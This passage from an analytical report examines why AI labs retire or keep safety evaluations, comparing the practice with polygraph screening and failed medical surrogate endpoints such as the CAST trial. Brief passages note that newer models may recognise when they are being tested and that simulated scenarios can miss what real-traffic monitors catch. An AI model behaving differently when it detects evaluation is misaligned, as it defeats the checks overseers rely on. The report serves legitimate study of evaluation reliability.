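The new index combines hundreds of benchmarks into a single score so that Anthropic can see whether progress is accelerating. By the time of Mythos Preview, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. Anthropic credited this to advances by human researchers, but it could publish few of the details. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score quite uncertain.

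CoBench is closer to real work. A model gets Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short of that. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that the test, rather than its impression, is misleading about the difference between the two models, because Mythos 5.1 tended to carry out shorter investigations.

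Anthropic's newer evidence is more relevant than the evidence it replaced, but harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could compare a 427-fold speed-up with a published threshold, but Anthropic redacted many of its measures of research acceleration from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

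The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much now depends on judgment. METR (2026) tested the model in September and thought it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to fully automate AI research. METR based this partly on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of its researchers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's threshold decisions are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". He thinks most of them turn out well, but he disagrees that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold for automated research. He notes that METR had estimated only days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3.

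Such an estimate measures the criterion itself, which none of the old tasks did. But Anthropic's threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, falls within the estimate's range of plausible values, so somebody still has to decide whether it has been met.

### Cybersecurity, biology and persuasion

Anthropic also replaced its hacking challenges with tests on real software. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all of Cybench within 30 attempts per challenge, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges Anthropic ran. The RSP has no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so Anthropic had used the challenges to track progress, not to rule out dangerous capabilities.

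One of these asks a model to exploit flaws in Firefox 147, with five runs starting from each of 50 groups of known crashes. Anthropic read the results and found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. The 250 runs were therefore much weaker evidence of a model's range than their number suggests. Anthropic ran a second version without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview remained well ahead. OpenAI could have used a check like this before recommending SWE-bench Pro.

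A lab can also keep a test and change its threshold. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts use a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count the critical errors out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. By the time of Opus 4.6, it had lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it had concluded, after consulting experts, that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. Groups using Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 averaged 8.4, 5.6 and 6.6 errors, so neither threshold would have triggered a warning. The new threshold may well be better, but a lab that relaxes a warning as results approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that the change is justified unless it has evidence that doesn't depend on the latest model.

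Labs have responded differently to high scores on tests that seemed saturated. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards took a test of running influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, keeping safeguards after high scores on biology tests that it suspected were saturated. Saturation alone is a weak reason to dismiss a high score, since a dangerous model would also score high. The simulated targets are a better reason, because success with them may not predict success with real people.

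### Why the labs dropped these tests

None of these retirements followed a study that found a weak relationship between scores and real outcomes. OpenAI said that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected real improvements in software development, but its evidence was that the test failed some correct answers and that models had memorized some of the tasks. It didn't compare how much higher-scoring and lower-scoring models helped developers. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a test with these flaws is unlikely to separate the best models well.

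Anthropic's research tasks are a partial exception. Opus 4.6 passed a threshold equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, while staff reported that it couldn't manage a typical week-long project by itself. In this informal comparison with an outcome, the high score predicted badly. But Anthropic had claimed only that a low score meant a model couldn't do the job, and the system cards give no sign that anyone tested this claim while the company relied on it.

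Labs have sometimes kept evaluations despite evidence that they predict poorly. When OpenAI announced the study in which Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, it still described them as part of its launch decisions. This differs from how it treated SWE-bench Verified, though there may be good reasons to keep Challenging Prompts, such as stress-testing.

Two labs are a small sample, and they choose which retirements to explain. A lab might also drop a test because it predicted badly and leave no public record. Still, the pattern makes sense, because saturation and faulty questions are much easier to see than poor prediction. A test that predicts poorly but isn't saturated could therefore stay in use for years.

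## Why do institutions keep tests after evidence against them?

Institutions sometimes keep a weak test even after reviewers have pointed out its faults. The US government, for example, has kept using polygraphs to screen its own employees after two official reviews, published 20 years apart, found too little evidence to justify the practice.

### What reviewers found about the polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions, and an examiner judges from the changes whether they are lying. Agencies use polygraphs to investigate specific events, such as a theft. They also use them for screening, in which the examiner asks general questions about spying or leaks without a specific event to investigate. In 1983, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the evidence was not enough to establish that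 screening works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) drew on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, and found that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. The committee declined to extend that finding to screening, because screening questions are general and ambiguous enough that people may not know whether their own answers are truthful, and because a trained spy might learn to control the responses the machine records.

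The committee then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a generous accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 90% of the time. Examiners can set the threshold to catch most spies or to clear most innocent people. The last three rows below follow from the committee's figures.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
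|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of failing | 5 | 51 |
| Likelihood ratio of passing | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The first setting implicates about 200 innocent people for every spy it catches. The second classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Investigating 41 people to find two spies might still be worthwhile. The danger is that eight spies pass, and officials may treat a pass as evidence of innocence even though it provides almost none under this setting.

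The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on for screening. It said that if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should only trigger further investigation. In this report's terms, the committee would have accepted demoting the polygraph to alarm use.

### What agencies did next

The Department of Energy began polygraph screening only in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from its laboratories. In April 2003, it proposed keeping its rules without significant change. Some members of Congress objected, and the department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) proposed testing far fewer people and never acting against an employee on the result alone. The final rule, in October 2006, required a specific cause for screening, except for some random tests. The Congressional Research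 Service reports that this cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

Other agencies expanded their polygraph testing. The Defense Department reported 11,566 tests for 2002, and ClearanceJobs (2012), a news site for people with security clearances, put the figure at over 43,000 a decade later. Part of that increase comes from how the department counted, because the earlier figure left out two intelligence agencies (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2014 intelligence directive allowed agencies to expand their polygraph programmes or start new ones.

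The government has limited what a polygraph result can decide, but it still uses the test. Under guidelines from 2017, agencies cannot refuse a clearance based only on the examiner's reading of the charts, according to ClearanceJobs (2018). *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators looking for leaks to journalists tested officers and civilians in August 2026. That was an investigation rather than routine screening, so the committee's criticisms apply to it less directly.

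### The agencies' reply

Agencies defend the polygraph by saying that it deters misconduct and prompts people to admit it. *Department of Defense Polygraph Program* (Jacobson, 1987), a report to Congress for 1986, already described it as a useful deterrent. A study the Defense Department commissioned in 2011 counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct, roughly one for every 11 tests, and concluded that the programme improves security.

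The National Research Council's committee partly accepted this argument. It thought that screening probably does deter some violations and produce some admissions, but it attributed these benefits to people's belief in the test, which can be strong whether or not the test works. It found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real. The count of admissions also doesn't show how much the same people would have admitted in an ordinary interview, or how many spies admitted nothing.

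So the reply may justify running the test but not trusting a passing result. The committee worried most about officials who overestimate the polygraph's accuracy and relax other precautions.

Safety evaluations could have similar side benefits. A lab that expects to publish a result may fix a fault before release, and staff who read the transcripts may notice something the test wasn't designed to find. As far as the public record shows, nobody has measured either effect, and neither would make a good score more believable.

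### Why weak tests last

**Sunk cost.** People often persist with something because they have already invested in it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students divided research money between divisions of an imaginary company. Those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money than those who were told that somebody else had chosen it. If the same is true of evaluations, the people who built a test are poorly placed to judge it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) argues that developers may resist retiring a benchmark to protect their earlier work, internal tools and reputation.

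The idea that sunk cost has led a lab to keep a weak safety evaluation is conjecture, and one clear example counts against it. OpenAI paid engineers to vet the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then abandoned the benchmark 18 months after publishing it.

**Uneven blame.** An official is more likely to be blamed for missing a spy after dropping a test than after following procedure and keeping a useless one. Two spy cases fit this explanation. The CIA kept the polygraph even though Aldrich Ames, an officer who sold secrets to Moscow, had passed it in 1986 and 1991. The FBI extended polygraph testing to more of its staff after the 2001 arrest of Robert Hanssen, who had spied for Moscow inside the bureau and had never taken the test. Two cases can't show that fear of blame drove these decisions, though, and the FBI may simply have believed that the polygraph would have helped.

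A safety team at an AI lab would plausibly face the same imbalance. If a model caused harm soon after the lab dropped a test for that danger, outsiders would ask why the lab had dropped it, even if the test had never predicted anything. No lab has published evidence that fear of such questions affected a decision, so this too is conjecture.

**Comparability with past scores.** This motive is better documented in AI. Anthropic concluded that its old research tasks no longer helped to rule out danger, but kept reporting them for Claude Mythos Preview specifically to compare models. San Joaquin and colleagues add less respectable reasons to keep an old benchmark, since a new one can interrupt a leaderboard, undermine earlier claims and complicate a company's publicity. They say ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, remained a standard partly because of its historical link with AlexNet,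 an influential early model.

A law can require a specific test, which takes the decision away from the people running the programme. This happened at the Department of Energy, where Congress made polygraph testing compulsory in 1999 and directed the department to cover 13,000 employees. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said that testing about 800 would be enough, but Congress widened the programme again the next year. The 2006 rule still requires a test when an employee's assignment involves another agency that insists on one, so one institution's rule can make another keep using a test it has lost confidence in.

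AI labs currently have more freedom because they write their own frameworks. When Anthropic replaced its threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers, the tests attached to that threshold lost their main purpose. The EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and classifying general-purpose models, as Eriksson and colleagues describe, but it doesn't prescribe particular ones. If regulators began naming tests, labs could end up in the Department of Energy's position. San Joaquin and colleagues see the opposite problem today, with weak benchmarks persisting through inertia because no rule requires anyone to reassess them.

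Institutions may keep a poor test because they have no substitute. The National Research Council found that no alternative had outperformed the polygraph and that none was likely to replace it for screening soon, but it still advised agencies not to rely on the polygraph. An agency with no good test still has background checks, limits on access and other precautions, and it may neglect these if it trusts a bad test. The committee also found that the government had made no serious effort to develop the science of detecting deception by any technique, so the government was partly responsible for the lack of a substitute.

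AI labs sometimes lack a good substitute for a flawed test. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-bench Pro as a stopgap and later retracted the recommendation. A lab without a substitute can still say that it cannot rule out a danger and add protections against it, as OpenAI did for biology with GPT-6 Astra.

**Legitimacy.** *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. Such procedures bring trust and resources whether or not they work, so organisations have reason to keep them separate from their actual work and avoid inspecting them closely.

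Polygraph screening is a good example of a test that institutions have kept despite evidence against it. The National Research Council listed public confidence among its possible benefits, and found that agencies did not collect data in a form that could be used to assess its accuracy. O'Neill (2026), drawing on 27 years at the CIA, calls the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. But the data are missing partly because agencies seldom learn which of the people who passed were lying.

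Evaluations give labs legitimacy, because system cards show governments and customers that somebody has checked the model. But the claim that labs keep weak tests for this reason is conjecture, because a lab that believed in its tests would publish much the same documents.

### Refuted claims in medicine

Claims can also persist despite evidence against them when no law or budget protects them. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed three medical claims from highly cited studies that large randomised trials later contradicted. They sampled articles citing the original studies and judged whether each still favoured the treatment.

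| Claim | Trials contradicted it | Articles still favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E protects the heart | By 2000 | 50% in 2005 |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1994 to 1996 | 62.5% in 2006 |
| Oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease | 2004 | 61.7% in 2006 |

Defenders of vitamin E and oestrogen offered reasons why the trials might not apply, such as differences in patients or doses, and some of those reasons could have been right. The articles favouring beta-carotene didn't discuss the contradicting trials, even a decade after they appeared. For all three claims, articles that cited the contradicting trials were less favourable, which suggests that many of the other authors didn't know about the trials or chose to ignore them.

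Citing a paper approvingly takes little effort, so Tatsioni and colleagues' study is better evidence about beliefs than about medical practice. Still, regulators have also left some drug approvals in place after trials failed. In AI, a researcher may know a benchmark only from other papers' results tables and never see the audit that found its tasks broken. That would keep a weak test in use even if nobody wanted to protect it. Nobody appears to have repeated the study's method on AI evaluations, although it would be fairly easy to do.

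### What labs gain from favourable tests

Labs also have a commercial reason to keep some tests. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that a lab has little incentive to retire a benchmark that makes its models look superior, and that flawed benchmarks often inflate scores. Their main example is Llama 4, which they say Meta tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI. These cases show how much labs value good scores, but neither shows a lab refusing to drop a test it knew was bad.

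OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence against the argument, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score and OpenAI wasn't giving up a lead. A lab retiring a test on which it was clearly ahead would be stronger evidence.

The incentive reverses for dangerous-capability evaluations, where a low score can spare a lab from having to add protections. A lab might therefore doubt a test more readily if it gives a high score than if it keeps giving low ones. Anthropic relaxed the warning threshold on its virus-protocol trial and treated a high manipulation score as inconclusive, and both decisions fit that incentive. It gave technical reasons for each, and outsiders can't tell from two decisions whether the incentive played any part.

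In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs AI Lab Watch, found that labs usually published results without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and the fourth was nearing saturation. OpenAI still concluded that the model had not reached its High threshold, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without human scores for comparison.

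He also argued that labs underestimated their models by testing them badly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the model's predecessor. Anthropic said the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

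One of his footnotes describes the closest thing to a documented case of a lab keeping a safety evaluation after evidence against it. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions, was saturated and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic left out that caveat and said only that the models were below the threshold. This might have been an oversight, or Anthropic might have had a reason that it didn't publish. Either way, someone who read only the second report would not have learned that Anthropic had stopped trusting the test for this purpose.

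Stein-Perlman chose his examples of poor testing to illustrate the problem, and says that the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. OpenAI's judgment could still be correct even if it was unsupported. It fits the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no dramatic benefit to novices, better than it fits o3's benchmark scores. Reporting has also improved in one respect since Stein-Perlman wrote. OpenAI's card for Astra gives indicative thresholds for several tests, which is roughly what he had asked for and called easy.

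### When keeping a weak test makes sense

Some reasons for keeping a weak test are good. Continuity is a good reason when the test's flaws affect successive models about equally, because the flaws then largely cancel out when a lab compares the models. It is not a good reason when a flaw grows from one generation to the next. If newer models have seen more of the answers, or recognise more often that they are being tested, changes in scores over time reflect this as well as any change in what the lab wants to measure.

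Low cost can also justify keeping a test if its alarms are few enough to follow up and nobody relaxes a safeguard because of a good result. Automated benchmarks are cheap to run, and developers can repeat them throughout training. A polygraph session may be fairly cheap as well, but at the more sensitive setting in the committee's example, 10,000 sessions would leave 1,606 people to investigate. A reassuring result can also do harm if somebody skips a better check because of it.

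The best reason to keep a weak test is that it may catch what stronger ones miss. Suppose a lab's main test flags 80% of dangerous models and a weaker one flags 30%. The main test alone misses 20%, but if the two tests' misses are independent, together they miss 14% (0.2 × 0.7). If the main test also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models and the weaker one 5%, also independently, acting on either flag raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 14.5%. For a severe danger, the extra detection would often justify the extra false alarms.

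A weaker test adds nothing if it flags only models that the main test already flags. Two simulated scenarios that a model recognises as tests are likely to miss the same problems, but a simulated scenario and a monitor of real traffic are less likely to. Supporters of the polygraph could argue that it catches things other methods miss, but the National Research Council found essentially no evidence on whether it adds to what those methods reveal. A lab can check its own records to see whether the weak test has ever flagged a real problem that its other tests missed.

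## What did medicine learn from surrogate endpoints that failed?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood value, that researchers use in a medical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Drug trials rely on surrogates, much as AI labs rely on evaluations, because the real outcome is slow, rare or expensive to observe. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe the cost of measuring real outcomes as a powerful incentive to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4% to 3%, a trial needs about 5,300 patients in each group, compared with about 63 to detect a change of half a standard deviation in blood pressure.

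The danger is that a treatment can improve the measurement without helping the patient, or while doing harm.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, although nobody had shown that suppression saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did, using encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

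The trial's design favored the surrogate. Patients first tried the drugs openly. They entered the main stage only if a drug cut their premature beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to a summary of the trial, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified by the end of March 1989. The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, so even the placebo group consisted of people whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed.

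The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final analysis, published in 1991, covers 1,498 patients over an average of ten months. It compares 432 patients on encainide with 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide with 318 on its placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among the 743 on placebo.

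| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755) | Placebo (743) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused these deaths. Fainting, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted anyone to the harm. Without a placebo group, the extra deaths would have been very hard to notice. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen roughly one more death than expected in ten months, among people already at risk of dying.

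The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. According to a later account, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they stopped it early too, because patients had an excess of cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug and the trial was unlikely to show a long-term benefit.

Prescribing fell quickly for the drugs that CAST had tested. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) reports that sales of their subclass, class IC, fell by 75% after the results came out in April 1989. Sales of the wider class I fell by only 12% the following year. Doctors still wrote 5.5 million prescriptions for class I drugs in 1995 and 2.4 million in 2000, according to *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from AHRQ, the US health research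 agency. General doctors prescribed more of them than cardiologists did. AHRQ suggests that cardiologists may have known the trial evidence better, and that general doctors may have seen more patients without heart disease, for whom nobody had shown the drugs to be deadly.

The number of people the drugs killed before the trial is disputed. The book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to deaths in a war. In response, Anderson and colleagues found that coronary deaths fell steadily nationwide while sales of the drugs rose and fell, and they ruled out an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. Their method assumes that deaths would have fallen in a straight line without the drugs, and it could easily miss a smaller toll.

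Doctors may also have drawn too broad a conclusion from CAST. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, published in 2025, argues that guidelines extended the warning, without relevant data, to related drugs and kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered. The trial enrolled people with few or no symptoms after a heart attack, and its preliminary report said nobody knew whether the results applied to others.

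### Why a correlation is not enough

Premature beats did predict death, but an invented example shows why that correlation wasn't enough for the doctors who relied on it. Suppose half of untreated patients have frequent premature beats, and 6% of those patients die, compared with 2% of the rest, for an overall death rate of 4%. A new drug then stops the premature beats in everyone.

If the beats caused the extra deaths, mortality falls to 2%. If the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, mortality stays at 4%. And if the drug also has a fatal side effect in 3% of patients, mortality rises to about 7%. The correlation among untreated patients and the drug's success in stopping the beats are the same in all three cases, so only a trial that counts deaths can distinguish them.

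A 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets, which used CAST as a leading example, described how surrogate endpoints can fail. The surrogate may not be on the causal pathway to the outcome, or it may be on only one of several pathways, and the drug may not affect the others. The drug may also have effects unrelated to the disease. Researchers can also make the opposite error and discard a useful drug because it helps patients in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure.

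Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He turned this into two conditions. Write λ for the rate at which patients reach the outcome at time t, S for the history of the surrogate up to then, and x for the treatment. The first condition is

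λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

In words, once researchers know how the surrogate has behaved in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received tells them nothing more about the risk. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. The second condition is

λ(t; S) ≠ λ(t)

which means that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. A correlation within patients can establish the second condition but not the first. CAST violated the first, since suppressing the beats with a drug did not give patients the low risk that people without such beats normally have.

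Prentice also stressed that whether a measure meets the definition depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but it would be unsuitable for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He thought it was impractical to look for a surrogate that worked for every treatment.

Prentice's conditions are hard to verify. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, restate them as four requirements: the treatment affects the surrogate, it affects the outcome, the surrogate is associated with the outcome, and the treatment has no remaining effect on the outcome once researchers account for the surrogate. The last requires proving a negative, and a small trial will often fail to detect a remaining effect simply because it is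 small. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition of a surrogate only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures.

Freedman and two colleagues had tried to soften the last requirement in 1992 by estimating the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − β_S / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If an effect of 0.40 shrinks to 0.10, the surrogate explains 75% of it. But the estimate is precise only when there is overwhelming evidence that the treatment affects the outcome. Such evidence is rare, and researchers who have it have little need of a surrogate for that treatment.

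### Comparing effects across many trials

Statisticians therefore moved from single trials to collections of them. For each randomised trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its effect on the outcome, β_i. They then fit a line through the trials:

β_i = θ₀ + θ₁α_i + ε_i

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. If it is near 1, researchers can predict how much a new treatment will change the outcome from how much it changes the surrogate. They can also calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate for which they could confidently predict any benefit. This threshold is useful because a surrogate may be good enough to trust only when the treatment's effect on it is large.

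A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting whether a treatment will help them. For instance, cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but part of the reason may be that they were healthier to begin with. If so, a drug that shrinks more tumours won't necessarily extend more lives. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that most trial-level analyses in cancer have found low correlations between surrogates and survival.

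Those low correlations may somewhat understate how well the surrogates predict survival. Patients whose cancer returns usually go on to other treatments, which can obscure a real difference in survival between the original groups. Noise in the estimates of α and β can also lower the correlation. But even a high trial-level R² applies only to the kinds of drug in the collection, and the relationship might not hold for a drug that works in a new way.

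### Why HIV viral load held up

The amount of HIV in a patient's blood, called viral load, is the usual example of a surrogate that succeeded. By the late 1990s, trials had shown that antiretroviral drugs that reduced viral load also slowed the progression to AIDS and death. US regulators came to accept sustained suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval, so companies no longer had to wait for patients to fall ill.

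HIV viral load had several advantages over premature heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint. The virus causes the disease, the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, and the best drug combinations reduced viral load enormously. Researchers also had many randomised trials to compare. But a 2000 pooled analysis of 16 trials found that viral load was an imperfect surrogate, because two treatment comparisons could show similar effects on viral load but different effects on illness. Viral load also doesn't measure a drug's side effects, such as those on the heart or liver.

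Another HIV surrogate worked for one kind of treatment but failed for another. Antiretroviral drugs raise patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and patients with higher counts do better. Interleukin-2, an immune treatment, also raised the counts, but two large trials that reported in 2009 found that adding it to antiretroviral drugs did not reduce the risk of AIDS or death.

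### Approving first and confirming later

The AIDS crisis also led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to create accelerated approval in 1992. This procedure lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition using a surrogate that is not fully validated, if the drug's effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

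Accelerated approval has done a lot of good. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites one estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years. Everyone involved accepts that some of the drugs will turn out not to work, so the procedure depends on identifying and removing them.

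Two contested withdrawals went very differently. The first involved Makena, a hormone injection that the FDA approved in February 2011 for women who had already had a preterm birth. In a trial of 463 women, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The surrogate was fewer early births, and the outcome that mattered was healthier babies.

The confirmatory trial took until 2019. Once doctors could prescribe Makena, few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited mostly abroad, largely in Russia and Ukraine. Among 1,708 women, births before 35 weeks were about as common with the drug (11.0%) as with the placebo (11.5%), and so were serious complications in the babies (5.6% and 5.0%). The company correctly pointed out that these women had been at much lower risk than those in the first trial, and it asked to keep the drug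 on sale for high-risk patients. FDA staff found no convincing benefit in that group either. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in 2019, a second panel voted 14 to 1 for it in 2022, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023.

Makena's second trial didn't reproduce the reduction in early births seen in the first, where the placebo group had an unusually high rate of them. Makena is often described as a failed surrogate, but that isn't quite accurate. Because the drug didn't reduce early births in the second trial, the trial gave no reason to doubt that preventing them helps babies. A confirmatory study can reveal a misleading first measurement as well as a misleading surrogate.

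Bevacizumab, a cancer drug sold as Avastin, is a clearer case. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against it, because it delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months in one trial. In two later trials the delay was roughly one to three months, and patients taking the drug did not clearly live longer in any of the three. They also had more bleeding, high blood pressure and other serious side effects. The manufacturer argued that delaying the disease was worthwhile in itself and that some patients benefited greatly, and many patients agreed. The FDA's commissioner revoked the approval in November 2011.

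| | Makena | Bevacizumab for breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2011 | February 2008 |
| Confirmatory results | 2019 | By 2009 |
| FDA staff propose withdrawal | October 2020 | December 2010 |
| Final decision | April 2023 | November 2011 |
| Approval to final decision | 12 years 2 months | 3 years 9 months |

Most of the difference came from the confirmatory trials. Bevacizumab's were largely under way when the FDA approved it for breast cancer, and they produced results quickly. Makena's trial had also started, but it still had to recruit most of its participants. The rest of the delay was procedural, because both companies refused to give up their approvals and asked for hearings. After FDA staff proposed withdrawal, the decision took 11 months for bevacizumab and two and a half years for Makena, which stayed on sale throughout.

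The FDA withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer, but the drug remained on sale for other cancers. European regulators had much the same evidence and kept it for breast cancer in combination with one kind of chemotherapy. Better evidence narrowed the disagreement, but regulators still had to decide how much a few months without tumour growth were worth.

### The 2022 reform and the trials that are still late

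Withdrawal is usually slow. Du and colleagues report that 23 US cancer approvals based on trials without a comparison group had been withdrawn by August 2025, after an average of 5.0 years. This average excludes another 67 approvals still awaiting confirmation, some of which may last longer before they fail.

Some confirmatory trials also can't settle the question. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes criticism that many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate rather than a definitive outcome.

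Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA had used that pathway to approve the drug despite weak evidence of benefit, and three of the agency's advisers resigned. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the reform lets the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way when it grants approval. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

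The FDA first completed the faster procedure in February 2024, when it withdrew approval of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, about seven months after proposing to. The case did little to test the procedure, because the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and a confirmatory trial had suggested that patients taking it died sooner. In *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*, a guide from the Association of Health Care Journalists, one critic of the agency described the withdrawal as a relatively easy decision.

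Late trials seem to have become less of a problem, but the counts aren't directly comparable. In 2022, government inspectors found that confirmatory trials were behind schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs that hadn't completed them. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) identified 33 studies that companies expected to finish at least a year late. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano) found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Seven were more than a year overdue, the median delay was about 4.6 months, and the longest was almost five years. This count included only studies whose deadlines had passed, whereas NPR's could include studies that were not yet due.

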